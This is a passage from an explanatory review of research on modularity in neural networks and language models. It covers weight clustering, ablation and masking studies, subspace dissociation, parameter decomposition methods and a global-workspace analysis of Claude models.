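Ordinary training left little separation. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, spectral clustering into four groups gave C = 0.24, compared with 0.25 for evenly spread weights. The algorithm doesn't check every possible division, so a better one might exist. After two rounds of fine-tuning with the clusterability loss, C reached 0.97. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) still solved the task when its components were completely separated.

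Versions of the paper differ on whether the separated clusters do different jobs. The second version reported that they do. The researchers switched off one cluster at a time, then all but one. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a single cluster was often enough to recognise a particular class. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for "truck", and another for "deer". But those results came only from the clustered network, and an arbitrary quarter of an ordinary network might also matter more for some classes than for others.

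The third version, which has a new title, drops the claim. It compares the clusters with those of non-modular networks and finds them no more specialised. It still finds smaller circuits. In the second version, the circuit for each class needed on average 61 per cent more parameters in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in the clustered one. Some of that difference may follow directly from the loss, because a matrix with four fully separated clusters keeps only a quarter of its weights.

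The GPT-2 results show how easily separate clusters can be mistaken for specialised ones. According to the main text, one or two of the four clusters were enough for most predictions in the modular model, whereas many predictions in the ordinary model needed three or four. According to an appendix, however, these numbers count the clusters that failed to make the correct prediction when left on alone, so a count of one means that each of the other three could make it by itself. If the appendix is right, the clusters in the modular model often duplicated one another's work.

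This would be unsurprising, because the clusterability loss rewards a lack of connections between clusters but doesn't reward different functions. Four clusters that have all learned the same thing can still achieve a low loss. Evidence from the transformer trained on modular addition supports this. Its internal representations looked very similar to those of ordinary networks on that task, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm despite its different wiring.

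### Training with a penalty on distance

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, got a much clearer division of labour. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train small networks to move around a grid while avoiding obstacles or to reach the correct key. Each neuron had a position on a plane, and long connections were penalised more than short ones. The penalty for a weight w across a distance d is log(d|w| + 1), apart from a small adjustment to the distance.

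At a distance of 1, the penalty is 2 log 2 = 1.39 for two weights of 1 but log 3 = 1.10 for a single weight of 2. Unlike the penalty on squared weights, this one favours a few strong connections. Training also occasionally swapped neurons' positions when that reduced the penalty, so neurons that needed strong connections could move closer together. The researchers then removed the weakest weights and neurons and trained the network further without the penalty.

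With a strong enough penalty, the networks divided into one module that used mostly vertical coordinates to control up and down movement and another that used horizontal coordinates to control left and right movement. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, which either might need.

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its weights with −50. In one key-finding network, this cut up and down moves by 95 per cent. In a network for the three-dimensional grid, it cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. The modules overlapped more in a key-finding network trained with a weaker penalty, where disabling the left-right module cut left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

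They also reversed the signs of a module's weights, which made the agent move the wrong way along that axis instead of hardly moving. In one of the key-finding networks, the ratio of successful to failed up and down moves fell from 37:1 to 9:1 when the researchers disabled the module, and to 1:103 when they reversed it. The function assigned to the module predicts this pattern, so the experiment is evidence for that function as well as for the module's importance.

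By the time modules appeared, the training had lowered the success rate by 11 to 13 per cent in the obstacle tasks, but by less than 1 per cent in the key task. On the video game Pong, the same training produced a single module.

The modules in these networks were easier to interpret than clusters in an image classifier, because they ran all the way from labeled input coordinates to outputs that were moves along named axes. A module that receives only vertical coordinates and connects only to "up" and "down" can't do much except vertical navigation. In an image classifier, recognising almost any object takes information from many parts of the image, and clusters in the middle of the network may all receive similar information.

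### Does dense wiring imply a shared function?

A network's n-cut does not by itself show whether its computation is modular. One reason is that the same function can have very different weights. In the four-neuron example, suppose that B is a ReLU neuron. If we divide its incoming weight and its bias by 8 and multiply its outgoing weight by 8, its effect on C is the same for every input, but the three weights are now 0.5, 8 and 4. The n-cut of {A, B}, {C, D} rises from 0.22 to 1.39, and even the best available split scores just over 1. The graph no longer shows the modules, although the network computes the same function as before. When Filan and colleagues trained networks directly for clusterability, they normalised the weights to make sure that the resulting clusters were meaningful.

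The most direct evidence on ordinary networks is also mixed. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, compared clusters of neurons with random groups of the same size from the same layer. He measured how much the network's performance depended on each group and how consistently the neurons in a group responded to the same input features. Some clusters were important and coherent in these senses, but others were not. A cluster in the weights is therefore a reasonable place to look for a functional module, but only an intervention such as Soligo and colleagues' can show that the cluster is one.

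Neurons can also share a function without being densely connected. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds groupings by comparing which neurons different tasks rely on, without using the connections between neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that syntax and semantics in language models can occupy separate subspaces while sharing many neurons. No clustering algorithm that assigns each neuron to exactly one group can represent that arrangement.

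## Modules as neurons that a kind of task depends on

A functional module is a part of a network whose removal harms one kind of task and leaves others largely intact. To find one, we need at least two tasks and two removals. If zeroing some neurons cuts a language model's accuracy at arithmetic from 90 to 50 per cent but barely affects its grammar, those neurons might be specialised for arithmetic. But arithmetic might also be more fragile than grammar, so that damage almost anywhere would harm it first.

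Finding a different group of neurons whose removal harms grammar but spares arithmetic would rule this out. Neuropsychologists call the combined pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks use entirely separate neurons. In a network of 100 neurons, one task might need neurons 1 to 90 and another neurons 11 to 100. Removing neurons 1 to 10 would then harm only the first task, and removing neurons 91 to 100 would harm only the second, even though both tasks need the 80 neurons in between. So we also need to know how many neurons the tasks share.

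### Masks over individual weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for functional modules among weights instead of neurons, because two tasks can pass information through the same neuron while using different weights to compute it.

Their method freezes a trained network and learns which weights can be removed without hurting its performance on one subtask. It multiplies each weight w by a mask value b, which is either 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so it adjusts a number l that sets the probability of keeping the weight, 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9. Each training step draws masks at random from these probabilities and measures the loss on the subtask. A penalty proportional to the sum of all the l values pushes the probabilities down, so a weight's probability tends to stay high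 only if removing the weight would increase the loss. At the end, the weights with a probability above 0.5 make up the module. The masks have to be binary because values such as 0.3 or 2 would rescale the weights and could give the network a function it didn't have before.

A mask might still select weights that can do the subtask but that the full network doesn't rely on. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted their masks, removing the weights that the subtask supposedly needs and keeping the rest.

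In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation. With the addition mask in place, an ordinary feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid outputs instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

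Another experiment tested whether a network would reuse the same weights for the same operation. The network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. A single adder would have been enough, but the masks for the two sums had few weights in common. In the LSTMs, the mask for a + b gave 100 per cent accuracy on that sum and 1 per cent, which is chance, on c + d. Inverting the mask gave 2 per cent on a + b and 100 per cent on c + d. The mask for c + d showed the reverse pattern. This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. The result was the same when the network received the pairs one after the other, which removed the need to compute both sums at once.

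Sharing therefore depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what the network did with them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must carry the numbers to an adder and do the adding. Someone who said this network contained "an adder" would wrongly predict that damaging the adder would spoil both sums.

### Grouping neurons by their causes or their effects

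Masks find a module only for a subtask that the researcher has already chosen. Another approach is to score how similar each pair of neurons is, then group similar neurons into clusters. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Neurons are similar upstream if they respond to the same features of the input, and similar downstream if they have the same effects on the output.

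Grouping neurons by their causes can conflict with grouping them by their effects. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ vary independently, and three neurons compute h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁ and h₃ = x₂. The outputs are y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂ + h₃. Grouping by causes puts h₁ and h₂ together because they are always equal, while grouping by effects puts h₂ and h₃ together because each affects only y₂.

Lange and colleagues measured upstream similarity by the covariance of two neurons' activations across inputs, and by how similarly the neurons responded to small changes in the input. They measured downstream similarity by how similarly small changes in each neuron affected the final layer. They also used the second derivative ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, which is large when one neuron's effect on the loss L depends strongly on the other neuron's activation. They then chose the clusters that maximised a modularity score, which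 is the share of all similarity that falls within clusters minus the share expected by chance.

In simple fully connected networks, the two upstream measures usually produced similar clusters of neurons, and so did the two downstream measures. But the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. Dropout greatly increased the modularity scores, just as it made the weight clusters found by Filan and colleagues more distinct.

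The claim that some neurons form a functional module is therefore ambiguous. Ablation groups neurons by their effects, while methods that look for neurons active together group them by what activates them. Attribution patching uses both, because its estimate multiplies a change in activation by a gradient.

### Four cognitive domains in six language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and three colleagues at MIT used attribution patching to compare the neurons that 46 tasks depend on. Eight of the tasks involved language, 20 involved formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine involved physical reasoning and nine involved social reasoning. The researchers chose these domains because each corresponds to a distinct network of regions in the human brain. They tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

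Each task consisted of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem with a small difference that changes the answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". In a social task, Ali feels joyful after winning a competition or sad after losing it. For each task, the researchers scored every MLP neuron at the last position before the answer and kept the top 0.1 per cent, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

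They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, and all six models showed a clear difference. When the researchers clustered the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

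They then tested whether one task's top neurons also mattered for another task. For example, while the model was solving 86 + 15, they could give the neurons for subject-verb agreement the activations they would have had on 86 + 16 and leave everything else alone. If this often made the model get such sums wrong, addition must depend on those neurons too. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

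| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the domain's other tasks | Points lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The double dissociation is strongest between language and the other domains. Ablating language neurons lowered performance in the other domains by about half a point, and ablating the other domains' neurons lowered language performance by 0.4 points. The dissociation is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between same-domain and cross-domain damage was not statistically significant in either direction. The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations.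 It would be about 19 if the four domains were weighted equally.

In a free-text example, Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5 per cent of language neurons to zero, the model's answer was physically correct but contained grammatical errors. When they instead set the top physical-reasoning neurons to zero, the answer was grammatical but wrong about the physics. This is what we would hope to see, but it is only one question.

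The pattern might have come from the datasets rather than the models, so the researchers ran the same analysis on the small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77 per cent of the time on the language tasks but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the reasoning tasks. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning tasks because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. The domains were much less distinct in GPT-2 than in the large models, and most of the remaining effect disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks.

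This makes it unlikely that the method finds four modules in any model that reads these prompts. It is less useful for working out what the large models' neurons do. When a model gives the same answer to both versions, attribution patching has little difference to trace, so we would expect a weak pattern whether or not the large models have separate systems for reasoning.

### How separate are the four domains?

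An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23 per cent of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6 per cent, which is still dozens of times more than two random lists would share. A domain is therefore not a single group of neurons that all its tasks use and other tasks ignore.

The domains also become less distinct as the lists get longer. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap is 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but random lists of that length would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5 per cent lowered scores by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on other tasks. This pattern looks a bit like the network of 100 neurons, where each task had a few neurons of its own and the rest were shared.

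The size of the damage depends heavily on the kind of ablation. The main experiment replaces each neuron's activation with one from a problem with a different answer, which removes the neuron's contribution but also pushes the model towards a mistake. When Han and colleagues used each neuron's average activation instead, the loss on same-domain tasks in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. Losses on other domains' tasks were about 0.6 points, so the neurons remained selective, but the model could mostly do without them. The researchers prefer their main method because average or zero activations can be unnatural. But unnatural activations would usually make the damage look worse, so they don't explain the small losses. Other neurons may have compensated.

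Minimal pairs probably make the domains look more separate than they are. If a neuron helps the model follow instructions or keep track of who did what, but is equally active on both versions of a problem, it scores zero. The method could therefore easily miss neurons that all four domains share.

The shared neurons within a domain might also reflect the form of the answers more than reasoning. The method scores neurons just before the answer, and many arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that simply make certain numbers more likely could appear on many arithmetic lists. Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain their result. Clustering the tasks by the meaning of their prompts recovered the four domains much less well, with an agreement of at most 0.39, but this check did not cover the answers. A stronger test would use the same answers, such as "yes" and "no",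 for tasks in every domain.

Finally, the researchers chose the four domains in advance, picked tasks as examples of them, and told the clustering algorithm to find four groups. The high agreement shows that the domains predict which tasks share neurons much better than random labels do, but not that they are the best way to divide up what the models do. Tasks that fall between domains, such as a word problem about colliding balls, would be more informative.

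### Groups found without preset tasks

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ordinary text instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million passages, most of them from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each passage, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's top prediction for the next token, and kept the five most important neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used a community-detection algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups, and kept the groups with at most 128 neurons.

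They tested the groups on new passages by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A group had to pass three tests on the same passage and in the same layers:

- *Necessity.* Setting the group's neurons to zero changes the prediction substantially, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
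- *Sufficiency.* Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero changes it little, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- *Layer necessity.* Setting the group's neurons to zero as well brings the divergence to at least 0.7. Without this condition, any group would count as sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

The sufficiency and layer-necessity tests spared a few neurons that were among the most important on more than 20 per cent of passages.

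One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. For example, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping the six neurons and four of the spared neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

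No single neuron in the group was necessary. On 100 passages where the group had passed the tests, the researchers kept only the group and the spared neurons, then removed one member at a time. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. The most influential neuron could perform most of the group's function alone, but two of the others could largely replace it. A researcher who ablated neurons one by one would have missed this module. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

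At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the new passages, in at least four layers for 8.7 per cent, and in at least twelve for 3.3 per cent. Some of this would happen by chance, since in a smaller run groups with shuffled members covered about 3 per cent of passages, compared with about 10 per cent for the real groups. Even a group that passes explains only part of a prediction, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working. However, Shilov and colleagues examined only the last position in each passage and assigned each neuron to one group at a time, so their method could easily miss real modules.

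These groups have much more specific functions than "language" or "physical reasoning". A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function. About 42 per cent complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20 per cent lower the probability of a particular word, such as "fraction". Only 3 per cent handle grammar, although they account for 15 per cent of the passages covered. Some of these labels may be wrong. The results also don't show that modules as large as the lists of Han and colleagues are absent, because the groups were limited to 128 neurons.

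Unlike the networks with two sums, some of the groups are reusable. One group of eight neurons supports addition in a range of passages. Sheridan Feucht and others had already found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that take part in addition whether the question is about numbers, months, weekdays or hours. This may fit the earlier finding about inputs and outputs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and all its layers read from and add to the residual stream, so different additions can easily have the same inputs and outputs.

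Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for large modules without choosing their functions in advance. They recorded each neuron's activation on a varied set of texts in three Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). Their algorithm assigned every neuron and every text to exactly one of K modules. It moved them between modules to increase the average activation of each module's neurons on that module's texts, while keeping the modules from becoming too small.

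The resulting modules had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When K rose from 10 to 20, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier given only the activity levels of 15 modules predicted a text's category with 82 per cent accuracy in the largest model. The best result with modules from other clustering methods was 79 per cent.

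This is much weaker evidence for functional modules than either set of ablations. The modules are "decoupled" partly because the algorithm assigns each neuron to at most one. Grouping neurons by when they are active is also an upstream method, and Lange and colleagues found that upstream groups can differ greatly from downstream ones. The classifier is only a probe, and without ablations we can't tell whether the model would write worse code if it lost its programming module.

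### Comparisons with the brain

Han and colleagues see their results as a sign that brains and language models independently developed a similar organisation. Neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise partly because using fewer neurons at a time saves energy. A language model's training doesn't penalise active neurons, so saving energy can't explain why the model specialises. Han and colleagues propose that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both when the model uses them together and when it learns, but their experiments don't test this. They also note that nobody has checked many of the 46 tasks against brain recordings, so the match is between groups of neurons and the researchers' expectations about which brain network each task would use.

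Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about three related models of about 7 billion parameters. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as one of those in an attention layer. They took 174 multiple-choice datasets and had ChatGPT 3.5 list the skills that each question required. They then linked skills to matrices by pruning a model separately for each dataset and measuring how much of each matrix survived. Skills that relied on similar matrices did not fall into standard categories such as memory or social cognition.

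Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether these links were useful for training. When they fine-tuned only the matrices associated with a group of skills, the weights changed more than when they fine-tuned a random selection of the same size, but accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. They compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, which in their account have specialised parts that rely heavily on interaction with each other.

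The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. In the larger models, the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, so a single weight matrix there would serve several domains even if its individual neurons were specialised. The fine-tuning result is also only indirect evidence about specialisation, because it shows where a model can learn a skill, not which parts it already uses for that skill.

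## Modules that do not line up with neurons

Removing groups of neurons can reveal a module only if the module consists of neurons. Suppose a small network reports the loudness of a sound, a, and the brightness of a light, b, and both numbers pass through the same two neurons:

h₁ = 0.71(a − b)

h₂ = 0.71(a + b)

Both neurons respond to both inputs, so neither is specialised. The output layer computes loudness as 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and brightness as 0.71(h₂ − h₁). With loudness a = 4 and brightness b = 2, the activations are 1.4 and 4.2. If we set the first neuron to zero, the network outputs 3 for both quantities. If we set only the second to zero, it outputs 1 and −1. Each ablation makes both outputs wrong, so a researcher who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the network has no modules.

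Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the two functions. The new coordinates, z₁ = 0.71(h₁ + h₂) and z₂ = 0.71(h₂ − h₁), equal a and b. Setting z₁ to zero and rotating back gives activations of −1.4 and 1.4, from which the network outputs a loudness of 0 and the correct brightness of 2. Setting z₂ to zero instead erases brightness and leaves loudness at 4. Ablating the two directions therefore produces a double dissociation, which ablating single neurons in this network could never do.

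### Unit, orthogonal and linear modularity

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Shreya Saha, Benjamin Bergen and Meenakshi Khosla define three levels of modularity. A network that qualifies at one level also qualifies at the levels below it in this list:

- *Unit-level modularity.* Two functions depend on separate sets of neurons.
- *Orthogonal modularity.* Some rotation of the activations puts the two functions in separate coordinates, as in the loudness example.
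- *Linear modularity.* Some invertible linear map does so. Unlike a rotation, the map may stretch and skew the space, up to a limit.

A small change to the example shows why rotations may not be enough. Let h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, so that the same inputs give activations of 6 and 2. The output layer now computes loudness as h₁ − h₂ and brightness as h₂, and these directions are not perpendicular. Removing the component along the loudness direction changes the activations to 4 and 4, which erases loudness but also doubles brightness from 2 to 4. A linear map can instead use h₁ − h₂ and h₂ as coordinates. Setting the first to zero and mapping back gives activations of 2 and 2, which removes loudness and leaves brightness at 2.

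Saha and colleagues learn a map that divides a network's activations into three blocks, one for each of two functions and a residual block for everything else. In recurrent networks, they train the map so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. They then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, map back, and measure accuracy on both tasks. A dissociation index summarises the result:

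D = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here sᵢ is the accuracy lost on task i when the researchers remove that task's block, and cᵢ is the accuracy lost on task i when they remove the other task's block. The index is therefore positive only if the smaller of the two intended effects (s₁ and s₂) exceeds the larger of the two side effects (c₁ and c₂).

One set of networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal for which to report. They were 87.2 per cent accurate on each task. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Removing the colour block cut accuracy to 55.8 per cent on colour and 84.6 per cent on motion. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects 2.6 and 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent accuracy, even a network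 that lost one task completely and kept the other would score only about 0.37.

The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues compared pointing away from a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks with no obvious computation in common. Earlier researchers had found specialised groups of neurons in such networks when the neurons used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, but not when they used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. The new networks showed the same contrast, with about 74 per cent of the softplus neurons varying mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh neurons.

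| What the researchers removed | Index in softplus networks | Index in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by which task they varied with | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Choosing the neurons by training instead of by their selectivity raised the tanh result only to 0.08. The practical maximum is around 0.8, because a network that pointed in random directions would be right a fifth of the time. The tanh networks therefore have no useful division into groups of neurons, yet either task can fail while the other stays mostly intact. The tasks still separate less cleanly than in the softplus networks.

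### How much of the separation comes from the map

A flexible enough map can make almost any description fit a network, so these results depend on their controls. For the motion and colour networks, only the linear map worked, and rotations scored close to zero whatever the size of the blocks. Saha and colleagues compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.010, compared with 0.26 for maps trained on the real answers. The index also stayed low, as it should, when one task was a version of the other with an added delay or distraction, never rising above 0.052.

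The map is therefore unlikely to create the separation, but the procedure does look for a favourable one. During training, the researchers regularly estimated how much damage each version of the map would do to its intended task, and they kept the most damaging version. The linear map also started from the best rotation. Small differences between the levels may therefore reflect this search more than the network. For example, the linear maps scored slightly worse than the rotations in the softplus networks, even though every rotation is a linear map.

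The ablations also show that the two tasks share a good deal of structure. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual block cut accuracy to about 72 per cent on both tasks. Overall, the networks have two separable parts and a shared one, much as ablations suggested that language models have a few specialised neurons and many shared ones.

The same networks contain information that they don't need. A single direction accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the motion evidence, and a nearly perpendicular one accounted for about as much of the variation in the colour evidence. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The blocks that did affect accuracy had about 15 dimensions each.

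The results for vision and language models are weaker because they come from retrieval tests. For images, Saha and colleagues rendered photographs in the styles of many paintings, then trained a linear map to put images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in another. They tested it on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as those in the content block. With a rotation the ratio was 7, and with a selection of neurons it was 1.1, close to no difference. In the ResNet family, even the linear map barely separated style from content.

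For language, the map had to separate a sentence's meaning from its grammatical form. Rotations and linear maps did this fairly well in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, but selecting neurons did not work at all.

According to the abstract, content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the paper reports no such ablation for these models. Its discussion describes such behavioural tests as a natural next step. Retrieval is a form of probing, so it shows what a block contains but not what the model uses it for. Maps trained on random labels failed, which rules out the possibility that a map could separate anything. But style and content are separate properties of the images themselves, so an untrained network would have been a useful comparison.

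### Taking the weights apart

Saha and colleagues must name two functions before they can look for them, and their maps describe activations, not the weights that produce them. Parameter decomposition does not require naming functions in advance. It writes the weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

The simplest component of a weight matrix has rank one, so it can be written as u vᵀ. It measures how far the incoming activations extend along the direction v, then adds u, scaled by that amount, to the output. In the loudness example, one rank-one component could compute loudness from both neurons and another could compute brightness. In the dark, b is 0, so the brightness component contributes nothing and we could delete it for that input without changing the output, even though both neurons are active.

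The hard part is deciding which components a network needs on a given input, and researchers have made the test for this stricter over time. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, then ran the network with only the highest-ranked ones, removing all the others at once. It trained the components to sum to the original weights, to reproduce the network's output when only a few were used, and to have low rank. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation.

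Removing everything else at once is also too easy a test. Suppose one component raises the score of "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unnecessary, but deleting either one alone changes it. A method that tests only the joint deletion would leave both out of its account of the network's behavior.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) deals with this by removing components in random combinations and by random amounts. It uses rank-one subcomponents of single weight matrices, which take much less memory. A small additional network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each position in the text. The method then draws a multiplier m for each subcomponent at random between g and 1 and runs the network with the weights

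W′ = Σ m u vᵀ

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training penalises changes in the output, which pushes importances up, and penalises the importances themselves, which pushes them down.

Random multipliers rarely produce the most damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps the random multipliers but adds a second set, which gradient ascent chooses to change the output as much as possible within the same limits. The five terms in its loss include two that measure the change in output under the random and adversarial multipliers, one that penalises total importance, and one that penalises any part of the original weights the subcomponents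 leave out.

The remaining term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms. Two such mechanisms that write to the same direction can merge into one rank-one matrix, and the penalty on total importance does not discourage this. VPD therefore multiplies each subcomponent's total importance by a logarithm of that total. A merged subcomponent that is fully important at 200 positions has a penalty of 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. Two separate subcomponents that are each fully important at 100 of those positions have a combined penalty of 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332.

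Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which the decomposition used about 10,000, and on average only 205 had any importance at a given position. When they varied the number allowed by a factor of eight, the number in use hardly changed. This is encouraging because some rival methods keep splitting their features into narrower ones when allowed more of them. Splitting fails under VPD because the fragments treated as unneeded can be restored at full strength and together produce the wrong output.

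The decomposition is still far from exact. When the model ran with only the subcomponents of non-zero importance, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. With random multipliers the loss was 2.84, a level it had reached after 27 per cent.

The adversarial results are worse. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had almost nothing to do with the original ones. VPD therefore falls short of its ideal, which is that the parts it marks as unneeded can be removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable. An adversary with thousands of parts to adjust can probably add up small leftover effects that would never combine in normal use.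 But then someone has to decide how much robustness is enough, and that decision affects which parts count as real.

Many of the subcomponents have recognisable functions. One responds to the word "it", and another to words that often come before "is", such as "there". The subcomponents don't line up with attention heads any better than with neurons. In the second layer, VPD found a pair that favour recent tokens in several heads at once, although one head puts most of its attention on the previous token and could be taken for the module that looks back one step. One of the pair was important at 96.7 per cent of positions and the other at 99.8 per cent. This evidence comes from the weights and how they interact on text, so it is less direct than ablating the pair.

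None of these pieces is as large as a module for language or arithmetic. In the theory, a full component would join subcomponents from several matrices into one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method to do this but rarely used it, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. They also assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they call a network modular in that sense. A network could meet this standard with 10,000 tiny parts that combine differently on every sentence. To find a larger module, researchers would need to identify a group of subcomponents that work together across many inputs and test the group by ablation.

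### A medium that many processes share

Many small parts can cooperate only if some can read what others have produced. Global workspace theory holds that the brain's specialised processors work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar workspace in the company's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

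They began with the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, averages the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over contexts, to say "spider" now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which the later layers change nothing. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of them, and it accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

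The basic intervention swaps two concepts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers exchanged only the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer became "6". On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the effect does not come only from some "8" already present in the "spider" direction.

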